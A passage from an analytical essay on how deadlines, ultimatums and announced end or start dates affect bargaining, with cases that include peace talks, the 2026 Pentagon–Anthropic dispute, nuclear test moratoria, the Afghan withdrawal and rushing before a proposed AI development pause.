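Deadlines raise the same difficulty. Suppose a government has ten disputes, and in five of them the target would give in to any firm demand. If the government sets deadlines only in those five, all its ultimatums will succeed, but the dates will have made no difference. Suppose another government makes the same ten demands without dates, gets its way in five, and then sets deadlines for the other five targets. If two of them give in, its ultimatums have a success rate of only 40%, but it has won two disputes that it would have lost without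 the deadlines.

### Why the format might not matter

Fey and Kenkel (2019) argue in *Is an Ultimatum the Last Word on Crisis Bargaining?* that ultimatums should look no more or less successful than other ways of negotiating. In their model, two countries dispute a prize, and one doesn't know how well the other would do in a war.

Suppose the prize is a territory worth 100. The target's army is equally likely to be weak, average or strong, so a war would be worth 20, 40 or 60 to the target, and only the target knows which. A war would be worth 20 to the challenger in every case. Even long and careful talks couldn't give a weak target 20 and an average one 40, because a weak target would copy whatever an average one said and did. Every target that settles must therefore get the same terms, and any target that could do better by fighting will fight. A single take-it-or-leave-it offer produces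 the same result.

The challenger does best by offering 40, which a weak or average target will accept. This gives it about 47 on average and leaves a one in three chance of war. If it offered 20, only a weak target would accept, and it would average 40. It would also get 40 if it offered 60, which every target would accept.

Being more flexible wouldn't help the challenger. If it planned to raise its offer after a refusal, even a weak target would refuse the first offer, so the challenger would learn nothing from the refusal.

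Fey and Kenkel conclude that a state free to choose how it negotiates would either issue an ultimatum or use a method that leads to the same result. If so, crises with ultimatums should end in war about as often as other crises, and their peaceful settlements should have similar terms. But a state that prefers another method might get a different outcome if it switched to an ultimatum.

The researchers checked the prediction against 406 international crises between 1918 and 2007, leaving out those between countries already at war. War followed in 8 of the 62 crises with an ultimatum (13%) and in 49 of the 344 without one (14%). They had no direct measure of how countries divided the benefits, so they used the countries' satisfaction with the outcome, and again found no clear difference.

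The data are consistent with the theory but can't confirm it. After Fey and Kenkel adjusted for features such as the involvement of major powers, their margin of error included anything from ultimatums cutting the odds of war by more than 75% to raising them by about 30%. The rates could also be similar because ultimatums raise the risk of war but governments mostly issue them to targets that are likely to give in. The result does count against the older view that ultimatums are exceptionally dangerous. Since about half of the targets in Sweijs's study refused, it also suggests that many refusals lead to something short of full-scale war.

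Fey and Kenkel assume that nothing the two sides do while bargaining changes how a war would go, which is especially doubtful for ultimatums with dates. An ultimatum that expires at once might satisfy this assumption, but one that expires in a month gives the target time to dig trenches and find allies. Their model also leaves out obstinate types, who might hold out for reasons unrelated to military strength.

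### What an unused ultimatum reveals

Being able to issue an ultimatum can hurt a party even if it never issues one. Ekmekci and Zhang (2024), in *Reputational Bargaining with External Resolution Opportunities*, study disputes that can go to court, arbitration or war if either side refuses to give in. In their model, some parties have a justified claim, which the court would uphold, and others don't. A justified party issues an ultimatum whenever it gets the chance, and an unjustified one sometimes bluffs.

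Suppose a company accuses a competitor of copying its patented pump. At any time, the company could give the competitor a week to pay or be sued. The competitor thinks there is a 50% chance that the patent is sound. A company with a sound patent would issue the ultimatum within a year 80% of the time, and a company with a doubtful one 40% of the time. If a year passes without an ultimatum, the competitor should lower that estimate to 25%. If the company had no way to sue, the competitor would have no reason to change its estimate.

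If the company bluffed more often, the competitor might let it go to court, where a doubtful patent would lose. Ekmekci and Zhang find that the option of going to court can help an unjustified party only if the other side already thinks there is a moderate chance that its claim is justified. When almost nobody has a justified claim, the option never helps and can hurt. Some American states forbid lawyers to threaten criminal charges during settlement talks because such threats seem to give an unfair advantage, but in this model the ban could sometimes help the party it restrains.

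### When a mediator sets the date

Fey and Kenkel's prediction covers only negotiations whose form the parties choose, and in peace talks a mediator often sets the deadline.

George Mitchell, a former American senator, had chaired talks on Northern Ireland for almost two years when he set a deadline of midnight on Thursday 9 April 1998. He had no punishment to threaten, but missing the date would have pushed a referendum towards the summer, when parades regularly led to violence. The British and Irish prime ministers came to Belfast for the last days, and the parties reached the Good Friday Agreement about 17 hours late. In May, 71% of voters in Northern Ireland approved it.

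The agreement left open exactly when paramilitary groups would give up their weapons. Disputes about this, among other things, led Britain to suspend the new regional government several times, once for more than four years. The deadline may have helped the parties settle partly because they could postpone their hardest question.

African Union mediators had been trying since 2004, in Abuja, Nigeria, to end the war in Darfur between Sudan's government and several rebel groups. The African Union set a final deadline of 30 April 2006, and the mediators presented a draft of more than 80 pages five days beforehand. The government was willing to sign, but the rebels weren't. The mediators extended the deadline twice, each time by 48 hours, while American and British officials pressed the rebels to accept. On 5 May one rebel faction signed. Another faction and the Justice and Equality Movement refused,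 and the war continued.

Laurie Nathan, a member of the mediation team, blamed "deadline diplomacy." Earlier dates had passed without consequence, so the parties had little reason to take a new one seriously. The rush also kept the mediators from working through the draft with the people who would have to live with it. More time might not have saved the talks, since the rebels were divided and both sides were still fighting. But the rebels in Abuja had only days to study a long text that others had written, whereas the parties in Belfast had argued over the main issues for months before Mitchell set his date.

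Pinfari's comparison of 68 negotiations over territorial conflicts suggests Abuja was the more typical case. He found that time pressure sometimes accompanied broad agreements, but durable ones came only with little or no pressure. Pressure did the most harm in complicated talks that covered many issues. Mediators may be more likely to impose deadlines on talks that are already failing, so the pressure may not have caused all the failures. The Good Friday Agreement is an exception, a broad agreement reached under pressure that has lasted.

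### The Pentagon's deadline for Anthropic

In February 2026 the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, gave an ultimatum to Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) describes the events that led to the ultimatum, most of which neither side disputes.

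American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and in July 2025 the defence department awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Anthropic's terms prohibited the department from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department told the company to remove all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the ones on mass surveillance and autonomous warfare.

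Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in emails to Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research, that Claude wasn't yet reliable enough for autonomous killing and that surveillance law had not anticipated AI. He also offered more than once to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

By then both sides had taken public positions. On 9 January Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services. The same month, Amodei published an essay that called for firm limits on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons.

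On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on Friday 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and prevent it from working with the department, the department's partners or any other federal agency, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. On 26 February Amodei publicly refused, saying the company could not "in good conscience" agree.

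At 3:47 p.m. on the Friday, 73 minutes before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for those that relied on them. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation, said that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, and called the decision final. The Pentagon had an alternative ready, and within hours OpenAI announced a deal with the department.

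The talks continued anyway. Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning, Michael emailed Amodei about a new draft of the contract and said he thought they were "very close", but they did not reach a deal.

### Two courts, two answers

The department had relied on two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California temporarily blocked one designation in March and ruled against it for good on 27 August. She found that officials had violated Anthropic's right to free speech by punishing it for criticising the government, and had given it no chance to respond first.

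Lin treated the ultimatum itself as part of her evidence. Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic as essential to national security only days before he declared it a danger to national security. Lin thought neither this threat nor Michael's friendly email was consistent with a real fear of sabotage.

In April a federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the other designation while the case continued. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the judges were reluctant to manage how the military obtained AI during a war and considered the possible financial harm to one company relatively contained.

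On 25 September the same court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The Associated Press' *Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's good intentions. But the majority held that the law concerned what the company did, whatever its reasons. Anthropic builds restrictions into Claude, so the department could reasonably fear that the company would use them to block work the department considered permitted.

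On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*) thinks the full court will probably agree, because since 2018 it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive.

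For now the department can keep Claude out of its own systems and the work its contractors do for it. The ruling doesn't bar the rest of the government from using Anthropic's products. In September, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) reported that the department had almost finished replacing Claude in its classified work. Michael said on television on 20 November that Anthropic was "definitely" still a supply chain risk (Freedom Bunker, *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026).

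### What the ultimatum gained

The department did not get what it demanded. Anthropic kept its two restrictions, and NDTV's *AI Models Now Pick Military Targets, Claude Among Most Willing* reports that on 8 October the company announced rules against using Claude to build targeting or fire-control software. Anthropic had told the appeals court that it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars, but it went public in November at a valuation of almost $2 trillion, so the penalty has not crippled it. Lin's ruling probably helped, because Hegseth's ban on all business between Anthropic and military contractors threatened far more of the company's income than the loss of the department's own agreement did.

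The department could have changed suppliers without an ultimatum, and Amodei had offered to help. The penalty added a warning to other AI companies that the department carries out its threats. It is less clear that the department got better terms from them. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026), OpenAI says its contracts with the department rule out mass domestic surveillance and directing autonomous weapons. The wording may differ in ways that matter to the department, such as who decides whether a use is allowed. Still, the similarity suggests that careful drafting might have satisfied both sides.

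A public deadline makes such drafting harder when the target has also made public commitments. In January Amodei might have accepted softer wording and presented it as an ordinary compromise. By 27 February, employees and customers who had read his essay would probably have seen the same concession as surrender. Hegseth had a similar problem, since his order covered every AI contract. In Leventoğlu and Tarar's model, two sides that both make high public demands still reach a deal, but each ends up worse off than if neither had made such demands. Anthropic and the department reached no deal, which can happen when backing down would hurt both sides so much that no compromise is acceptable to both.

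Anthropic had been refusing in private to drop the same two restrictions since the autumn, so publicity can't explain the whole outcome, and Anthropic might have refused a private ultimatum too. Michael's email does suggest that the two sides came closer in private after the deadline than they had in public before it, but it gives only his view.

If the department had mainly wanted Anthropic's agreement, it would have had good reason to keep the deadline private and let Amodei describe any deal as consistent with his principles. Lin concluded that officials wanted to make a public example of the company. If she is right, a refusal served their purpose almost as well as agreement would have, much as Serbia's refusal would have suited Austria in 1914.

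## Can the other side wait out an announced end date?

An ultimatum puts pressure on its target because things will get worse for the target after the deadline. When a party instead announces the day its own effort or restraint will end, the other side may expect things to improve after that date, and if it can last until then, it may never need to concede. Boycotts, military campaigns and test moratoria can all have end dates, as did the six-month AI pause that an open letter called for in 2023.

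### When waiting pays

The shop owner in the earlier example was losing 2 a week and would have lost 30 by giving in, so he could outlast a ten-week boycott. Suppose the organisers announce twenty weeks instead. On the first day he expects to lose 40 by waiting, so he should give in at once. But if he holds out for more than five weeks, he will lose less by waiting out the rest than by giving in. The organisers' leverage shrinks every week because he has less left to lose by waiting.

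If the target of a boycott doesn't know when it will end, the remaining wait he expects doesn't shrink as the weeks pass. Suppose he thinks the boycott has a 5% chance of collapsing each week. He then always expects it to last about twenty more weeks, however long it has already lasted, so giving in always costs him less than waiting.

Some opponents can also use the wait to hide their strength. Suppose a government is deciding whether to bring its army home from a foreign war. It would lose 60 by staying, 100 by leaving if the insurgents then launched an offensive, and nothing by leaving if they did not. It thinks there is a 40% chance that they are strong enough to launch one. If they attack while it is deciding, it learns that they are strong and stays, because 60 is less than 100. If they keep quiet, it learns nothing, because weak insurgents would be quiet too. Its expected loss from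 leaving is then 40, so it leaves. Strong insurgents should therefore keep quiet if they would rather fight after the army has gone.

Fetzer, Souza and colleagues call this "lying low" in *Security Transitions* (2021). In their model, the government can still change its mind, which gives the insurgents a reason to mislead it. If the army will leave on a fixed date whatever happens, the insurgents no longer have that reason, but they may still save their fighters and ammunition for afterwards.

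### Why a known last round matters

End dates raise a different problem when both sides are holding back. Suppose two countries decide every year whether to test weapons. If neither tests, each gets 75, and if both test, each gets 45. If only one tests, it gets 100 and the other gets 10. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so if they decided only once, both would test.

Repetition can change that if a country that tests this year has to expect the other to test every year from then on. Suppose there is a 50% chance after each year that the rivalry will continue for another. The rivalry then lasts two years on average, so two countries that never test can each expect 75 a year, or 150 in all. A country that breaks the truce gets 100 that year and can expect, on average, one more year at 45, for a total of 145, slightly less than it would get by keeping the truce.

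More generally, let *t* be the payoff from breaking the truce, *r* the payoff when both hold back and *p* the payoff when both test. The truce can last only if the chance of another year is at least

(*t* − *r*) / (*t* − *p*).

In this case, the minimum chance is 25/55, or about 45%. If holding back together were worth only 65 and testing together 35, the minimum would be 35/65, or about 54%.

Now suppose both countries know that the fourth year will be the last. Neither has anything to lose by testing in that year, so both will. Since they will test in year four anyway, neither can be punished for testing in year three. The same reasoning, called backward induction, applies to each earlier year, so the truce never starts.

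Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, compared the two kinds of ending in an experiment with 390 students in Los Angeles. The students played for money, some with the first set of payoffs above and some with the second. In half of the sessions, a student rolled a four-sided die after each round to decide whether the game continued. In the other half, everyone knew the number of rounds in advance. To match the lengths, Dal Bó compared games with a 75% chance of continuing, which lasted four rounds on average, with games of exactly four rounds.

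| Players who cooperated | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random ending, four rounds on average | 46% | 41% | 39% | 35% |
| Fixed ending after four rounds | 35% | 22% | 19% | 11% |

These figures leave out the first three games with each kind of ending, when the students were still learning. By the last round of the fixed games, cooperation was about as rare as in games with only one round. The known ending also made players less cooperative from the start, even though both groups could expect the same number of rounds at that point.

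The payoffs mattered too. With a 50% chance of continuing, both players cooperated 19% of the time under the first set of payoffs, which meet the condition for a lasting truce, and only 3% of the time under the second set, which don't. Even when a random ending left a 75% chance of continuing, most players defected. Dal Bó and Guillaume Fréchette found in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* that cooperation fell to low levels as players gained experience wherever the payoffs failed the condition.

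### How quickly cooperation unravels

A third of Dal Bó's players cooperated at the start of a four-round game, although backward induction implies that none should. Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel investigated this in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017) by re-analysing five earlier experiments and running a new one at New York University. Students in the new experiment played 20 or 30 games, each with a known length of four or eight rounds.

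With practice, most players settled on cooperating until a certain round, as long as the other player did too, and then defecting. Someone who expects her partner to defect in round seven does best to defect in round six, so cooperation broke down earlier as players gained experience, but this change was slow. In eight-round games with favourable payoffs, the most common round for cooperation to break down moved earlier by about one round every ten games. At the end of the experiment, close to 90% of players still cooperated in the first round.

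Embrey and colleagues also used the students' choices to simulate play with much more experience. In that favourable version, first-round cooperation could stay above 80%, but in the other three, cooperation soon fell below 10%.

A longer truce is easier to start because it increases what a country gains if both sides hold back, but not what it loses if the other side tests. Suppose each of the two countries will either test every year or hold back until the other tests. A country that holds back while the other tests loses 35 in the first year, regardless of the truce's planned length. If the other also holds back, it gains 65 over four years compared with testing from the start, or 185 over eight. So it should hold back if it sees at least a 35% chance that the other will do the same in a four-year truce, or at least a 16% chance in an eight-year one.

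Governments rarely repeat the same truce thirty times, so a truce with a known end date may last for much of its term. However, officials who study the problem may think further ahead than students do.

### The handover in Afghanistan

Fetzer and colleagues tested whether insurgents in Afghanistan lay low while a NATO-led coalition handed security over to Afghan forces between 2011 and 2014. The Afghan government announced the districts for handover in five batches. Coalition troops first moved into a supporting role and later closed their bases and left.

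The researchers used declassified military records of more than 200,000 insurgent attacks and NATO surveys of about 370,000 Afghans. They measured the effect of the handover by comparing changes in violence between districts where Afghan forces had taken charge and districts where they hadn't yet. The two groups had followed similar trends beforehand. After the handover, incidents with casualties fell by roughly a tenth.

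The effect of the troops' departure was harder to measure, because commanders may have closed bases first where they expected little trouble. That could explain why a simple comparison shows no rise in violence. So the researchers used each district's distance from the ten large airfields through which the coalition flew out its heavy equipment. The coalition tended to close the most remote bases first, so this distance helps predict when a district's troops left. The method works only if distance didn't affect violence after 2011 in some other way, and the researchers adjusted for several possibilities, such as distance to ordinary airports.

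By this estimate, the departure nearly doubled the number of incidents with casualties, though the margin of error ranges from a rise of about 6% to more than a tripling. In the surveys, the share of residents who said security had improved rose by about 3 percentage points after the handover and fell by about 18 points after the troops left.

Two other explanations fit only half of this pattern. If the Taliban had fought mainly because foreigners were present, or if Afghan forces had been better at keeping order, violence should have stayed low after the bases closed. A third possibility is that Afghan troops did well only while they had foreign support, but the researchers found no sign that air support, bomb clearance or medical evacuation became more effective during the handover.

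The later violence by itself is weak evidence about announced dates, since insurgents benefit when foreign troops leave, with or without notice. The lull beforehand is better evidence that the insurgents were waiting. But the coalition announced every withdrawal, so the study can't show how much the announcements added.

NATO had said that the handover to Afghan forces would depend on conditions rather than the calendar. That gives little protection if the condition is low violence, because insurgents can meet it by waiting. In July 2013 the US Defense Department reported that Afghan forces were performing effectively and had lost no major bases.

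### The dispute over the Doha date

On 29 February 2020, the United States and the Taliban signed an agreement in Doha under which all foreign troops would leave Afghanistan by 1 May 2021 and the Taliban would stop groups such as al-Qaeda from using the country to threaten the United States. The Taliban then largely avoided attacking American troops but kept fighting the Afghan army. In a shorter article about the same research, Fetzer and his co-authors warned in 2021 that their findings were a bad sign for the final withdrawal. President Biden had by then postponed the deadline to September. He later moved it to 31 August, and the Taliban took Kabul on 15 August.

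General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded American forces in the region, told Congress that the agreement had badly hurt Afghan morale by setting a definite date for the end of American help. Biden argued that the agreement had left him to choose between withdrawing and sending more troops, because the Taliban would have resumed attacks on Americans after 1 May.

A known date could have done this damage by giving Afghan officers reason to surrender earlier and earlier. An officer who expects his army to collapse in September has reason to make a deal with the Taliban in July, and if he expects his colleagues to make deals in July, he has reason to make his in June. Many units did surrender through local deals.

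But the Afghan air force relied on foreign contractors to maintain its aircraft, and those contractors would have left with the troops under any timetable. The Taliban had also bargained for a withdrawal date and might not have signed the agreement without one. The collapse is therefore strong evidence that the departure mattered, but much weaker evidence about the effect of announcing a date.

### The moratorium of 1958 to 1961

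In August 1958 President Eisenhower offered to stop nuclear tests for a year from the start of talks on a test ban, unless the Soviet Union resumed testing. The talks opened on 31 October. A week later, Eisenhower complained that the Soviet Union was still testing (*Statement by the President Concerning the Continued Testing of Nuclear Weapons*, 1958), but it soon stopped too.

Eisenhower later extended the American testing halt to 31 December 1959, which Time's *The Atom Nuclear Test Debate* described as his deadline for a workable agreement on inspection. The two sides reached no agreement by that date. In *Statement by the President on the Expiration of the Voluntary Moratorium*, Eisenhower (1959) declared the United States free to resume testing but promised to announce any resumption in advance.

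From then on the halt had no end date, which in theory should have made it easier to sustain. It lasted another twenty months. At the end of August 1961, during a crisis over Berlin, the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it did so on 1 September. It carried out dozens more tests that autumn. A series of that size takes months to prepare, so the Soviet Union had probably begun preparing while the halt was still in force. The United States resumed underground tests within weeks, but didn't begin a large series in the atmosphere until April 1962.

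Such a head start makes a truce harder to keep. Suppose a country that breaks the truce in the earlier example gets 100 for two years instead of one before the other can respond. The truce can then hold only if the chance of another year is at least 67%, up from 45%. Leaving the end open helps only if neither side can gain much by moving first.

### Gorbachev's moratorium

The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev halted his country's nuclear tests on 6 August 1985. *Soviets Won't Test A-Arms if U.S. Doesn't* (Los Angeles Times, 1985) reported that the halt would last until the end of the year and that he would extend it if the United States also refrained from testing. The Reagan administration declined. The White House said it needed tests to maintain its deterrent and wanted on-site measurement of Soviet tests, the article reported.

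Gorbachev extended the halt anyway, to 31 March 1986 and then until the next American test. In April, after two American tests in three weeks, his government declared that it was free to resume testing, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Ends 8-Month Moratorium*. It did not do so, and in August he extended the halt to 1 January 1987.

These dates put little pressure on Reagan. The United States could keep testing during the Soviet halt, and when the halt ended it would face only the same Soviet testing as before. The Wilson Center's *Proposal on the Expiration of the Unilaterial Soviet Moratorium on Nuclear Testing* (1986), a secret memo to the Soviet leadership, counted 23 American tests during the halt and warned that further restraint might harm Soviet security. It proposed resuming only after the first American test of 1987, and at about the old rate, to keep the goodwill the halt had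 earned. Soviet tests resumed at the end of February 1987.

Gorbachev may have been trying to reach Reagan's critics in Western Europe and the United States. FBIS (1986), an American government service that monitored foreign broadcasts, thought the August extension was meant mainly for them. Von Hippel (2019) writes in *The Decision to End U.S. Nuclear Testing* that the halt had a substantial impact on Western public opinion. If so, the leverage came from halting the tests and repeatedly extending the halt, and it took years to affect American policy.

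### The law that set an end to testing

Gorbachev announced another halt in October 1991, and France suspended its tests the following year. This time Congress responded with a law that President George H.W. Bush signed very reluctantly, according to von Hippel. It banned American tests until July 1993 and then allowed up to 15, mainly for safety, until 30 September 1996. It banned all tests after that "unless a foreign state" tested, as quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Nuclear Weapons Tests*. The president also had to give Congress a plan for a multilateral ban by the same date.

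According to the Congressional Record, Senator James Exon told the Senate during the debate why he had opposed a simple one-year halt to testing. He feared that scientists at the Nevada test site would take it as a sign that the site was closing, and leave. He said that allowing some tests first would help keep them there and let the country finish its safety work before testing stopped.

The July 1993 date forced the new Clinton administration to decide whether to extend the halt to nuclear testing. Thomas Graham, an American arms control negotiator involved in the debate, recalls in *The CTBT and the Origin of the Moratorium* (2021) that nobody in the government was arguing for a longer halt in February. Yet in July Clinton extended it to September 1994, on the condition that no other nation tested. France had made a similar promise in January, tied to American and Russian restraint (Congressional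 Research Service, 2003). China tested in October 1993, but Clinton kept the halt and extended it again in March 1994.

Talks on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty began in Geneva that January. When senators tried to loosen the 1996 cutoff, the administration warned that doing so could delay or derail the negotiations, according to the Congressional Record. Clinton signed the treaty on 24 September 1996, six days before the cutoff.

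### Why the 1996 date helped

Gorbachev had set a date for his halt to end, so a country that waited it out would see Soviet tests resume. Congress instead set a date for American testing to stop, and from October 1996 the United States would not test for as long as no other country did. The exception for foreign tests worked like the strategy that sustains a truce in the repeated game, and there was no known last round from which the truce could unravel.

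The September 1996 cutoff was also harder to move. Eisenhower and Gorbachev could extend or end their halts by announcement, but a president who wanted to test after the cutoff could do so only if another country tested or a new law allowed it. The years before the cutoff also gave negotiators time to write a treaty, which a nine-month halt alone would not have.

Circumstances helped at least as much. The Cold War was over, Russia and France had already stopped testing, and the United States had carried out more than 1,000 tests and had little need for more. In 1995 the members of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty also agreed to finish a test ban by 1996, so diplomats had a shared target apart from the American law. France and China carried out last tests before they signed. Moniz (2022), in *Statement from Ernest J. Moniz on the 30th Anniversary*, calls the law the foundation for the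 treaty, but Graham's account supports the narrower claim that the law's first date made a new government choose a policy sooner than it otherwise would have.

The treaty has never entered into force, and the US Senate rejected it in 1999. Nuclear tests by India and Pakistan in May 1998 had already lifted the law's ban on American tests, but Clinton kept the moratorium.

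## What do rivals do before an announced start date?

An announced end date for a restriction can lead others to wait, but an announced start date can lead them to hurry, because the restriction won't cover what they finish before then. Fishing fleets, landowners and the French government have all hurried before such a date, though some people with similar notice have not.

### How a rush can use up a pause

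Suppose governments announce that in twelve months all AI labs must stop developing more capable models for six months. If the labs work 25% faster until then, they make fifteen months' normal progress in twelve. When they resume at their old speed after the pause, they are three months behind where they would have been without it, so the rush has cancelled half the delay the pause would have caused.

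In general, a pause of *P* months announced *N* months ahead delays progress by *P* − *sN* months, where *s* is the speed-up. The table shows the delay, in months, from a six-month pause.

| Speed-up before the pause | 1 month's notice | 6 months' notice | 12 months' notice | 24 months' notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.9 | 5.4 | 4.8 | 3.6 |
| 25% | 5.75 | 4.5 | 3 | 0 |
| 50% | 5.5 | 3 | 0 | −6 |

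In the last example, labs would end up six months further ahead than if nobody had announced a pause. Even in the first, AI would be more advanced than without the announcement until the fifteenth month, halfway through the pause.

The calculation assumes that labs return to their old speed afterwards. They might be slower if they borrowed heavily or exhausted their staff, or faster if they kept the extra chips they bought.

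A lab has a particular reason to hurry before a pause, because the pause would preserve any lead it has. If two labs are level and only one speeds up, it starts the six-month pause three months ahead and has the better model throughout. If both speed up, they remain level and both bear the downsides of rushing. If the lead outweighs those downsides, this is another prisoner's dilemma.

It is unclear how much faster labs could go. Factories make a limited number of advanced chips, so if every lab tried to buy more at once, they might mainly drive up prices. A lab could move chips from serving customers to training new models, but it would lose revenue. Rushing can also cause training runs to fail, which wastes time and money. If governments monitor how much computing power labs use, they may respond to a rush by moving the start date earlier.

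Labs that are already racing may also be unable to go much faster. But fishing crews have responded to notice of a closure by fishing more, even in open waters, where the same argument implies that boats should already be competing until there is no profit in sending another.

### Fishing, drainage and logging

In September 2013, word began to spread that the Phoenix Islands Protected Area, a part of the Pacific belonging to Kiribati, might close to all commercial fishing. It closed on 1 January 2015. *The blue paradox* (McDermott, Meng and colleagues, 2019) used satellite records to compare fishing there with fishing around Kiribati's other islands. The two areas followed almost identical trends until the news came out, after which the expected closure caused fishing in the protected area to rise by 130%. The extra fishing equalled the amount that the ban later prevented in a year and a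 half.

A ban that lasts for decades can make up for that, but by this measure a one-year closure with the same notice would have done more harm than good.

An Atlantic closure produced no such rush. In September 2016 President Obama created a protected area off New England and gave most commercial fishing boats two months to leave. Tuna boats seemed to become more active there during those months, but *Fishing activity before closure, during closure, and after reopening* (Lynham, 2022) found that they were just as active in nearby waters, probably because fishing was good that autumn. The squid and mackerel boats did not come at all, since their main seasons had not begun. Less than 1% of these fleets' fishing had ever taken place in the area, so they had little to gain by hurrying.

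Landowners can also act before a rule takes effect. After officials in North Carolina proposed stricter rules on draining wetlands in 1999, owners drained 15 to 20 times the usual annual amount within a few months. Lueck and Michael (2003), in *Preemptive Habitat Destruction under the Endangered Species Act*, take that figure from a newspaper report. Their own research is about the red-cockaded woodpecker, an endangered bird that nests in old pines in the same state.

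Under American law, an owner whose trees housed these woodpeckers could lose the right to cut those trees, at an estimated cost of $30,000 to $200,000 per colony. So anyone with ageing pines near a colony had a reason to fell them before the birds moved in.

Lueck and Michael examined 1,199 plots of private forest between 1984 and 1990. A plot of 50-year-old pine had a 44% chance of being cut if there were no colonies within 15 miles, and a 51% chance if there were many. Owners in areas with many colonies also cut their trees up to 3.3 years earlier on average. That average probably reflects large changes by a few owners. One of them, Ben Cone, began cutting his pines at 40 years instead of 80.

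They estimated that early cutting removed between 5,090 and 15,144 acres of suitable forest, which might have housed 25 to 76 colonies under ideal conditions. They could not tell whether the law did more harm than good, because it also protected trees where woodpeckers already lived. The owners faced a risk of restriction at an unknown time rather than on a fixed date, so the case is stronger evidence for the motive to cut early than for the effect of a particular amount of notice.

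### Oil, coal and groundwater

Economists use the term "green paradox" for the possibility that announcing a future limit on fossil fuels will increase their use today. An oil producer that expects to sell less in twenty years has a reason to sell more now, which lowers the price and encourages people to burn more.

Norman and Schlenker (2024), in *Empirical Tests of the Green Paradox for Climate Legislation*, tested this with the Waxman-Markey bill, a plan to cap American greenhouse gas emissions that Congress debated in 2009 and 2010. They used daily betting-market prices to track the bill's chances of passing. When its chances rose, the price of oil for future delivery fell. The link was stronger on days when the odds moved sharply, usually because of committee meetings scheduled well in advance, so it is unlikely that falling oil prices were raising the bill's chances instead.

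Norman and Schlenker estimate that passing the bill would have raised world oil consumption at the time by 2%. The bill never became law, but the debate alone added about one day's worth of global consumption. An earlier study, *Green Expectations* (Lemoine 2017), found that coal futures prices rose when the Senate's climate effort collapsed in April 2010. Lemoine estimated that the effort may have added over 12 million tons of carbon dioxide emissions before it collapsed, which is less than the United States emits in a day. Norman and Schlenker point out that the Deepwater Horizon oil spill happened at about the same time, which makes the effect of the collapse harder to isolate.

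Buyers do not always rush to buy when prices fall before a start date. In November 1990 President Bush signed a law capping sulphur dioxide from the dirtiest coal-fired power plants from January 1995. In *Should we be Worried about the Green Paradox?*, Di Maria, Lange and van der Werf (2012) found that the price of coal for immediate purchase was about 9% lower in 1990–92 than in the previous three years. Yet the affected plants did not buy more coal overall than comparable plants.

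The affected plants bought most of their coal from mines under contracts that lasted about ten years on average, so they could not easily take advantage of the lower price. But plants that bought more than 40% of their coal without such contracts increased their purchases by about 14% relative to the other affected plants. Some states also required plants to get advance approval of their plans for meeting the cap, and those plants switched to cleaner coal early. AI labs with fixed orders for chips and electricity might be similarly slow to speed up before a pause, and a government could require them to submit plans for the pause in advance.

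Californian farmers have had much longer notice. A 2014 law requires local agencies to bring groundwater use down to a sustainable level by the early 2040s. In *Anticipatory Effects of Regulating the Commons*, Bruno and Hagerty (2025) compared neighbouring agencies that faced different cuts and found that farmers neither pumped more water nor began to save it. A summary from UC ANR, the University of California's agricultural research service, says the comparison covered 73 pairs of neighbouring areas and showed no difference in planting or well drilling. Bruno and Hagerty attribute this to farmers giving little weight to profits so far in the future, so the finding would offer little reassurance about an AI pause due in a year.

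### France's last nuclear tests

A government may rush to act before a ban because it intends to obey it. France had not tested a nuclear weapon since its moratorium began in April 1992. On 13 June 1995 its new president, Jacques Chirac, announced eight more tests in the South Pacific, to run from September to the following May. According to the Los Angeles Times' *France to Resume Nuclear Weapons Tests* (1995), he wanted to finish them in time to sign the test-ban treaty. The tests would give French scientists the data they needed to replace live explosions with computer simulations. The Independent reported that France had been slow to realise that a ban might come, and that Britain and the United States had shown more foresight.

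France's rush to test led to international protests and boycotts of French goods, according to the CTBTO, the organisation preparing to enforce the treaty. Chirac stopped in January 1996 after six tests. Strategic analysts quoted in The Moscow Times' *Nuclear Test Costs Dwarfed Benefits* thought the political damage had almost certainly outweighed the military gain.

Still, France signed the treaty that September and later dismantled its Pacific test site. Without the last tests, Chirac's military advisers might have opposed signing. Six more explosions may have been worth accepting for a lasting ban, but they would be harder to justify for a ban due to expire after six months. An AI lab allowed to finish a last training run would start the pause with a more capable model, and could build on it as soon as the pause ended.

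### Stockpiling before the chip controls

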